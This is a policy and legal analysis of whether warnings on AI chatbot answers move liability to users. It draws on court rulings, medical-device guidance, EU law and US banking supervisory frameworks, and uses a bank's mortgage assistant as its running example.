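Experts can also use AI at work without simply adopting its conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had help from the chatbot from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's text, perhaps because they also questioned and examined the patients. The comparison does not show that they would have caught an error, because the researchers did not count the mistakes doctors caught.

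People are also good at confirming an error once someone has pointed it out, as clinicians were in Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes. A reviewer who is shown a suspicious sentence beside the relevant evidence has a much easier job than one who must first find the sentence.

### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking everything makes sense only if it takes less time than doing the work without AI. Let R be the time to review the model's output, p the chance that it needs correction, F the time to correct it, and D the time to do the task from scratch. Full checking saves time when

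R + pF < D

Suppose a lawyer needs 120 minutes to summarize a lease. Checking that a model's summary leaves nothing out requires reading the whole lease, which takes 100 minutes. If one summary in five needs another 30 minutes of correction, checking and correcting take an average of 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 106 minutes, so the model saves 14 minutes. A lawyer who skims instead saves far more, and a busy firm may reward that.

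Checking an answer takes much less time when the answer is easy to test. It may take an hour to find the right precedent and a minute to confirm that it exists, but confirming that it is still good law and supports the argument can take nearly as long as the original research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. So when there is no easy test and a warning is supposed to make up for that, people are least likely to check.

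To check the answer properly, the mortgage customer would have to find the contract and work out the fee, or call the bank. Either would have answered the question without the assistant. If employees checked every conversation instead, at three minutes each, the bank would need 5,000 hours of work a month, or about 31 full-time employees. Checking a sample takes much less time but does not protect the customers whose conversations nobody read.

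### A trial of the warning alone

None of these experiments measured how many errors real customers catch because of an ordinary warning over several months. The example bank could find out by randomly assigning customers to see the assistant with or without its warning. Both groups would still see a notice that they were talking to an AI. Each customer would stay in the same group throughout, so the bank could see whether the effect faded.

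The bank could run the trial without planting any errors, while its software for comparing quoted fees with contracts was in shadow mode and not yet blocking answers. Each night the software would identify that day's false fee statements, and the next morning employees would give the affected customers the correct information. The bank would record how many of these customers had opened their contract, checked the fee schedule or contacted staff before the correction, and how many had already acted on the false statement.

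Suppose 5% of customers without the warning checked a false answer and 10% of those with it did. The bank would need about 430 false answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the software found 100 false answers a month across both groups, the trial would take about nine months. Five banks of the same size could together reach that number in two months, but they should continue longer to see whether customers began to ignore the warning.

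The bank should also count customers who received a correct answer but called a branch anyway or gave up on a repayment that would have saved them money. If the warning led five more customers a month to check a false answer, the bank could compare that benefit with the number of customers the warning discouraged from using a correct one.

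## Whether a warning moves responsibility to the user

Suppose the customer with the older mortgage contract asks the example bank to refund the fee of 100, and the bank refuses because it warned customers, in a line under the chat window, to check the assistant's answers. Whether it can refuse depends on the applicable law and on what else it told the customer. Courts, regulators and legislators have four main reasons for giving such a warning little weight.

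A firm may have a duty that it cannot transfer to the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline had to take reasonable care to make its chatbot's answers accurate.

A warning may also contradict the firm's other claims about its product. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the MHRA, the UK's medical-device regulator, does not accept a general disclaimer as proof that a product is not a medical device if its manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

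The user may have no way to check the output. In the US, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software for clinicians from medical-device rules, but only if the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for its recommendations.

A statute may forbid firms from excluding liability. Article 15 of the EU Product Liability Directive does so for harm from defective products, including software.

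A warning can still help a defendant. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia relied partly on warnings when it ruled for OpenAI.

### How regulators decide what a product is for

Medical-device law applies to a product if its intended purpose, the use for which its maker supplies it, is medical. The maker then has to show that the product is safe and performs as intended. Under UK regulations, the maker's labels, instructions and promotional materials determine the intended purpose. The regulator, the MHRA, wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developers make no medical claims for it.

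The 2026 guidance applies this test to ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A scribe that only summarizes the conversation, for a clinician to review and correct, is not a medical device. The same software becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

In another example, the maker describes a scribe as purely administrative, with disclaimers that it gives no clinical suggestions. But users can ask for "generated insights", which include diagnoses and treatments, and the sales material mentions this feature. Users see an on-screen warning that the feature does not replace traditional diagnosis, but the MHRA still considers the product a medical device because of what the feature does.

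The regulator also calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction". Makers should first reduce a risk through design, then add other protective measures, and only then consider a warning. For a scribe, this could mean removing the insights feature or blocking any diagnosis the clinician did not mention. The guidance does not bind makers as legislation does, but it shows how the regulator reads the law.

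A hallucination does not by itself change a product's intended purpose. If a summarizing scribe once invents a diagnosis, the MHRA does not conclude that the maker meant to sell a diagnostic tool. But it does expect the maker to reduce the risk, because these models are well known to hallucinate.

The TGA, Australia's medical-device regulator, is slightly stricter about disclaimers. It rejects them if the manufacturer makes medical claims or if the product has features consistent with a medical device. It also considers how a reasonable user would use the product.

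Another of the TGA's examples may be more relevant to suppliers of general chatbots. A developer releases a language model for general information, then discovers that people use it for diagnoses and treatment advice. The TGA says the developer must either add controls that prevent the system from giving health advice, or withdraw it and seek approval for the new use. The TGA does not offer the option of adding a notice that the answers are not medical advice.

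A product's label can differ from what the product does. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes a TGA report in which developers claimed that their scribes only summarize notes, while users reported that the scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments. The TGA has since asked suppliers what their scribes do. According to Harradine's *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, the TGA also plans to review health chatbots, after which suppliers would have to remove any medical functions or register the product.

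The wording of an answer may matter too. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of delegates at a meeting in February 2026, which are not the regulator's policy. The delegates thought a model that tells users "You have this disease" is likely to be a medical device, but they did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice. They also thought that simple disclaimers were insufficient and that a product's function and risks should decide whether it is a medical device. The distinction between the two sentences gives patients little protection, since a frightened person may act on either one.

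For health chatbots in the United States, the argument against disclaimers relies more on inference. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and stated that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Martin and Peile argue that this statement does not settle whether the product is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also consider a product's design, how the maker distributes it, and what the maker knows about its actual use. The agency's regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, supports that general point. Martin and Peile go further and treat a lack of guardrails against self-diagnosis as evidence of what OpenAI intends, but they cite no FDA decision that does the same.

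### Software that a clinician can check

The US exemption for clinicians' software dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
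2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them.

A notice that tells doctors to use their own judgment does not meet the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the data it needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested it. The explanation should describe the data behind the software well enough for doctors to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation and note any missing or unexpected data.

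In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatment options for advanced kidney disease. It identifies the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's data match the criteria for each treatment, and reports any expected information missing from the record. A doctor can open the guidelines and check whether the software applied them correctly. If the software showed only the name of a treatment and the words "verify before use", the doctor would have the same responsibility but would have to find the evidence alone.

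The doctor also needs enough time, so the FDA does not consider the fourth condition met when software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision. An alarm that warns of sepsis or a stroke is therefore a device, even if it comes with a full explanation.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, but the statutory conditions stayed the same. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved the time limit from its discussion of the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The FDA also relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.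 This can cover software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

Covington notes that the guidance still doesn't make clear when a decision counts as time-critical. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official added only that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail the condition.

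The same official said a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. This will probably be difficult for many models. A supplier can display the retrieved documents but may be unable to describe the training data in enough detail for a doctor to assess it. The model's own explanation would not be a reliable substitute.

The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review a recommendation, even though they may not do so. The FDA bases its time limit on automation bias, for which it cites only a 2004 conference paper. The trial in Pakistan suggests that enough time alone does not prevent this bias. The FDA suggests that some makers may need usability tests, but it makes no specific recommendations about what those tests should show.

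Chatbots for patients cannot use this exemption. The FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, though under other policies it may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Australia has a similar exemption, also limited to software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must show how it generated its recommendation. It is still a regulated device, but its maker does not have to register it.

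### Customers who relied on an answer

The mortgage customer's complaint most resembles *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

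Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given inaccurate information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

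The example bank is in a similar position, since it also chose to answer customers' questions through a chatbot. However, the tribunal did not rule on a warning. Its decision mentions no notice that the chatbot might be wrong, and Air Canada referred to contract terms without providing a copy of them. The decision also does not specify whether the chatbot used a language model, and because it came from a small-claims tribunal, it does not bind other courts. The bank could argue that its warning made it unreasonable to rely on the answer, but the customer could reply that the bank offered the chatbot for this kind of question.

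English courts have considered the same argument about advice from people. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favorable credit reference but said it did so "without responsibility". An advertising agency relied on the reference and lost money, and the House of Lords held that the disclaimer protected the bank.

In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a mortgage lender missed a serious defect, and the buyer sued despite a disclaimer. Parliament by then required such disclaimers to be reasonable, and the House of Lords held that this one was not. The buyer had little bargaining power and could not easily pay for a second survey, while the surveyor was doing ordinary professional work and could insure against mistakes. The mortgage customer also has little bargaining power, but could check the contract for much less than the price of a survey.

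Firms in Germany may face similar claims. *KI-Chatbots* (2026) argues that a judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm shows companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, and applies the ruling to insurance brokers.

Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026), a tabloid report, describes a 60-year-old Danish man who allegedly stopped paying rent on ChatGPT's advice, became homeless, and is suing OpenAI. A warning might matter more in his case than in one brought by someone who hadn't used ChatGPT, because OpenAI addresses its warnings to its users.

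### People whom an answer describes falsely

The person harmed by an answer may never have seen the warning. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit was real but did not involve Walters.

Riehl had access to the real complaint and knew from experience that ChatGPT's output could be fabricated. OpenAI had warned users about inaccurate output, and during the conversation Riehl received a message from ChatGPT that it could not open the link to the complaint. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

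In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in these circumstances would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages because he had suffered no actual loss. The warnings supported the first ground. Together with OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, they also supported the second.

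The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI, because the only known reader was skeptical, checked the answer and told no one that it was true. A state trial court's decision also does not bind other courts, so the ruling gives little support to a bank whose customer believed its model's answer and paid a fee.

A year later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in LG München I (2026), granting two publishing companies an interim injunction against Google. When people searched for one company's name together with a German word for "scam", the AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes above the search results, wrongly associated the publishers with subscription traps and with other companies.

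German courts had generally held a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. But the Munich court considered the overview Google's own statement, because the software had organized the material in its own words and made connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) treats the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual.

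Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not blindly trust AI. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. It added that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

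The court noted that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court therefore did not decide whether an explicit warning in the text would have changed the result. It awarded no damages, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management.

The Aachen Regional Court issued another interim injunction in autumn 2026, over Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) recounts that the system attributed another professor's criminal conviction, suspension and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor alerted Google the day a colleague discovered the answer, but Google refused to act, and a lawyer's letter did not help. Pfitzer presents the case as a test of whether a search company can simply point out that its technology makes mistakes. The court still prohibited the statements.

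The German cases and *Walters* differ in their legal claims and their readers, as well as their warnings. Walters wanted damages and had to show that OpenAI was at fault, while the publishers wanted Google to stop making the statements, which does not require fault under German law. Riehl was an experienced user who had the original document, but anyone could have searched for the publishers or the doctor and believed what they read.

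### Liability that a firm cannot exclude

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not careless, for harm from defective products. Software counts as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet.

Article 15 forbids firms from limiting or excluding this liability toward the injured person by contract. A clause stating that users rely on a model's output at their own risk could not defeat such a claim. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, has a similar rule but does not expressly mention software.

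A warning can still affect whether a product is defective. Article 7 of the new directive defines a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the maker presents the product, including its labels and instructions. But the directive's preamble states that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Under Article 13, a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a patient who ignored a clear and specific warning might receive less.

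The directive would not help the mortgage customer, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers harm such as injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so it could help a patient who took the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

Even then, the patient might struggle to show that the false answer made the software defective. The preamble states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether to treat that advice like the newspaper column or as a fault in the software.

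In the UK, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 also prevents a trader from using a contract term or a notice to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury from negligence.

### When a warning contradicts the advertisement

Under US consumer-protection law, what the firm promised also matters. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) explains that fine print may fail to correct a misleading claim, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. The commission's *.com Disclosures* (2013) adds that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one. The commission cannot enforce this law against banks, but banking regulators enforce the same ban on deceptive practices.

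Suppose the example bank advertises "accurate answers about your mortgage in seconds" and adds in small gray type that answers may be wrong. The small type contradicts the promise, so it would probably not protect the bank from a claim that the advertisement was misleading. If the bank instead described the assistant as a tool for finding pages in its fee schedule, a reminder to read the page would be consistent with that description. This advertisement would be more honest, but the bank might still have to compensate a customer who received a false answer about a fee.

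### Where warnings have counted

The table covers the main examples, including two in which the firm relied on a link or on users' general knowledge instead of an explicit warning. The last column distinguishes rulings, laws and regulators' statements from commentators' inferences.

| Situation | Effect of the warning or similar information | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist who knew ChatGPT's limits disproved its answer and did not publish it | Helped OpenAI win | Ruling in *Walters* |
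| A bank gave a credit reference "without responsibility" | Protected the bank | Ruling in *Hedley Byrne* |
| A surveyor disclaimed responsibility to the buyer of a modest house | Did not protect the surveyor | Ruling in *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* |
| An airline's chatbot gave a wrong answer with a link to the correct rule | The link did not protect the airline | Ruling in *Moffatt* |
| Google's AI Overview falsely described two publishers | Users' general knowledge that AI makes mistakes did not protect Google; the court did not test an explicit warning | Interim ruling in Munich |
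| A clinical scribe has a disclaimer, but its maker makes medical claims for it | Does not show that the scribe is not a medical device | Express statements by the MHRA and TGA |
| Software recommends treatments to clinicians | An instruction to verify is not enough; clinicians must be able to review the basis | US statute and FDA guidance |
| OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment | May not settle whether it is a medical device | Inference by Martin and Peile |
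| A defective product injures someone in the EU | Cannot exclude liability, but may affect whether the product is defective or how much the person receives | Product Liability Directive |
| Fine print contradicts an advertisement in the United States | Does not cure a false claim | Express statement by the Federal Trade Commission |

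## What financial supervisors, health regulators and EU law ask firms to do

Courts usually act after someone has been harmed, while supervisors and legislators try to prevent harm by telling firms in advance which controls to run. Few of these instructions bind the example bank, though. US financial regulators have mostly published advice about AI. EU law sets binding duties for software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, but requires very little of an assistant that answers questions about mortgage fees.

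### US model guidance leaves out language models

Model risk management is a bank's practice of listing, validating and monitoring its models and deciding who is responsible for each. For 15 years, US banks based it on SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announces the new guidance to national banks.

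Under what the agencies consider sound practice, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, then compares its outputs with actual outcomes and watches for deterioration. It also has experts challenge the model's design, choosing people independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

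In a footnote, they exclude generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can plan and act with little supervision. Their reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Because of the exclusion, the guidance would not cover the language model behind the example bank's assistant, or a second language model acting as judge. But it would probably cover the filter, a trained classifier that scores messages, because the agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so the guidance would not cover a program that looks up a fee.

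The guidance is not binding, and the agencies promise not to criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. For tools outside the guidance, they expect a bank to set controls through its ordinary risk management. The bank therefore can't treat the footnote as permission to run its assistant unchecked. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks.

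In September, an umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that the agencies' examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC followed in November.

### What OCC examiners may look at

The OCC's framework, Bulletin 2026-54, applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots and does not mean that a system is smarter than people.

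One of the framework's sixteen components covers a system's purpose. Under it, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The example bank would have to decide in this document whether the assistant should answer questions about older mortgage contracts.

Another component, on human control, describes both a human-in-the-loop and a human-on-the-loop, who watches the system while it runs and, in Morrison Foerster's summary, has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The right amount of human involvement may depend on how much harm a mistake could do, how independently the system acts, whether someone can undo the action, and how many cases there are.

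In practice, it is hard for a person to intervene in a busy chat service. At 100,000 conversations a month, more than two start every minute, day and night, which is too many for one employee to read, let alone check against customers' contracts. To keep a person meaningfully on the loop, the bank would need software that flags suspicious conversations and an employee with the power to switch off a feature when something goes wrong.

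The OCC also suggests that monitoring and live observability cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A random sample can track average performance but will usually miss a rare error, so the bank has to decide in advance what a rare but harmful error would look like and have software search every conversation for it.

For accountability, a bank may name responsible executives and an owner for each use of AI. Its internal reports may include incidents, exceptions to controls, and payments to customers harmed by mistakes.

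The framework's frequent use of "may" is deliberate. The OCC states that the framework creates no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that banks need not use it to assess themselves. It will probably still influence banks, since they have good reason to prepare answers to questions an examiner may ask. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind.

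### Brokerage firms and their records

FINRA's rules bind US brokerage firms. Its annual oversight report explains how those rules may apply to new technology but adds no rules. FINRA describes the 2026 edition as an evolving library of information. The law firm Debevoise goes further in its *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which describes the edition as "articulating expectations" for governance, testing and monitoring.

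FINRA's 2026 edition suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, have people carry out regular checks, have business and technology experts formally approve each use, and test for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. It describes all of these as steps firms "may want to consider". On AI agents, it mostly raises questions, such as where a person should approve an agent's actions and how a firm should track those actions.

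The 2027 edition, published on December 7, 2026, is more specific. It suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log their activity in detail, and make clear who can shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA is concerned that agents may go beyond their intended scope and that a hallucination may lead them to make further errors. A quarter of its member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

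FINRA's suggestion about payment systems is stricter than the design in the mortgage example, in which the assistant prepares a transfer and the customer approves it. A brokerage firm that followed the suggestion would probably have the assistant link to the ordinary transfer form instead.

### Two other banking supervisors

In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published SS1/23, a statement on model risk that does not exclude AI. It sets out expectations rather than rules, and it applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. As the blog post *Agent Risk Management* explains, its five principles are to identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them properly, validate them independently, and reduce the remaining risk. The statement also expects a senior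 manager to take overall responsibility.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority addressed assistants like the example bank's more directly in an August 2024 circular on generative AI that deals with customers. The authority holds a bank's board and senior management accountable for what the system does. In the early stage of deployment, it expects a person to stay in control so that outputs are accurate and not misleading. Customers should be able to opt out or ask for a person where possible. Banks should also tell customers about the system's limitations. A warning could meet this last expectation, but the bank would still need the other measures.

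### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses whether an individual can repay a loan, sets prices for life or health insurance, or works as a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. They also include AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that does the same for a law firm.

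An assistant that only explains mortgage fees is therefore not high-risk. Article 50 requires that its users be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system, but it sets no accuracy standard for the answers.

Suppose the bank also buys a system that reads mortgage applications and recommends which to refuse. This system is high-risk. The company that developed it is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the system itself, it would have both sets of duties. Five articles matter most here:

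- Article 12 requires the provider to build in automatic logging of events throughout the system's life. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works.
- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.
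- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- Article 26 requires the bank to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data about the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

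Article 12 does not specify which events a lender's system must log. The Act has a detailed minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It is unclear whether a provider could comply by recording the time and result of each recommendation but not the passages given to the model. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If a rejected applicant complains after nine months, the bank may have deleted the log, unless other law required the bank to keep it. Financial firms must keep these logs as part of their records under financial law, which often sets longer periods.

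Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy by itself, as the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests. The requirement that people can override and stop the system is more useful, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes oversight from control and points out that controlling a system in real time is often infeasible. A bank might therefore have a competent person in charge of a system who never sees its individual mistakes.

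None of the five articles yet applies to these systems. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most of them. Under amendments agreed in 2026, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as lending and insurance, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a firm that breaches them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI has applied since August 2, 2026.

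### Medical devices after release

If software counts as a medical device, the law already requires its maker to look for faults after release and report the serious ones by a deadline.

| Place | Monitoring | Time limit for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The maker actively collects and analyzes data throughout the device's life | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat |
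| Great Britain | Similar duties, which came into force on June 16, 2025 | The same |
| United States | The maker reviews and investigates complaints, and the FDA can order further surveillance of some devices | 30 days in most cases, 5 working days when urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |

These duties can cover near misses. Suppose software that recommends doses suggests ten times the correct amount, and a nurse notices in time. In the EU, an incident can count as serious if it might have led to a death, even if nobody was harmed. In the United States, the maker must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

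Device makers in the EU must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of the device's benefits and risks. This rule could matter more for language models than the deadlines, because many of their errors are minor on their own. One invented symptom in a patient's notes may have no effect, but a sudden increase in such errors could mean a supplier has changed the model.

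US hospitals must report deaths connected with a device to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, normally within ten working days. These reports depend on someone noticing the error and connecting it to the software, but a false sentence in a clinical note can easily look like a doctor's mistake.

A scribe that is not a medical device falls outside these rules, so a hospital that wants its supplier to monitor and report errors has to put those duties in the contract.

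### The requirements side by side

The table leaves out the Hong Kong circular, which is narrower than the others. "Not specified" means the text sets no particular requirement of that kind.

| Instrument | Logging | Monitoring | Human review | Testing | Accountable person | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 | Model inventory and documentation | Ongoing, including comparison with real outcomes | Experts challenge the model, not each output | Usually before first use | Clear roles for each activity | No, and language models are outside its scope |
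| OCC framework | Documentation that supports audits | Average performance and rare harmful events | In or on the loop, depending on the consequences | Depends on how much the use matters | Executives and an owner for each use | No; it is a resource for examiners |
| FINRA reports | Prompts, outputs, model versions and agents' activity | Ongoing | Regular checks of outputs | Privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy | Someone with authority to shut agents down | The reports are not, but FINRA's rules are |
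| UK statement SS1/23 | Documentation | Ongoing | Not specified for each output | Independent validation | A senior manager | No, but it states what the supervisor expects |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic, kept for at least six months | By provider and deployer | Trained people who can override and stop the system | Before release, against measures set in advance | The deployer assigns people to oversee the system | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
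| Medical-device law | Complaints and incidents | By the maker after release | Depends on the device | Evidence of safety and performance | In the EU, a person responsible for compliance | Yes |

The table also shows that little of this is specific to language models. Only FINRA explicitly suggests storing prompts. Nobody sets a maximum rate of false answers, so each firm has to decide what rate is acceptable.

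### Where the texts are silent on warnings

The US financial texts do not forbid warnings that tell customers to check an answer, but a bank cannot cite any of these texts as evidence that such a warning is an adequate control. FINRA's 2026 section on generative AI does not mention these warnings, and none of the OCC framework's sixteen components is devoted to them.

SR 26-2 does not mention customer warnings either. It comes closest when it discusses urgent cases in which a bank has to use a model before validating it. The agencies describe it as sound practice to determine appropriate controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, and to inform the people concerned of the model's limitations in addition to those controls.

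The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks. It does not state whether a notice such as "verify before use" counts toward human oversight. Such a notice might help a loan officer stay aware of automation bias, but Articles 14 and 26 also require training, authority and the means to override the system, which a notice would not provide.

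Medical-device law is clearer. The EU regulation on devices ranks warnings below safe design and protective measures, as the MHRA does for ambient scribes.

### Objections from firms

At roundtables with the Bank of England in February 2026, firms complained that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as AI agents multiply, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). They also felt that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Their complaint is reasonable if they mean that a person cannot approve every step.

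US supervisors instead ask for controls that match the possible harm. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, favors lighter oversight for low-risk uses. The example bank could have employees read a sample of conversations and use software to check the rest. Small banks have a stronger case for lighter oversight, because building such software takes about as much work for 1,000 customers as for a million.

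Some firms hope to save money by having AI oversee other AI. According to Shaping Tomorrow, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, said in a May 2026 toolkit that members are already experimenting with this and that concern about control and accountability is growing. Such a system can check every answer, but it may miss the same errors as the model it oversees.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes SR 26-2 for not settling who governs AI agents. The article's answer is that every existing department, including legal, procurement and internal audit, has to update its assumptions. It also asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

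Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners do not need a new rulebook because they already have the tools. *Agent Risk Management* reduces an examiner's questions to what standard the bank set, how it tested the system, whether the system passed, and whether an informed outsider would find the approach reasonable. The example bank could answer all of these about its mortgage assistant without waiting for a regulator.

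That reply is only partly convincing, because an examiner can still tell a bank that the standard it set for itself was too low. A single permitted error rate would not solve the problem, since a wrong branch opening time and a wrong mortgage fee do different amounts of harm. Worked examples would help more. The FDA and the MHRA describe particular products and explain whether each counts as a medical device, and bank supervisors could publish similar examples for chatbots that quote fees.

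Others think the US approach is too weak. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. If examiners can identify problems but struggle to act on them, the framework will depend largely on banks' willingness to cooperate.

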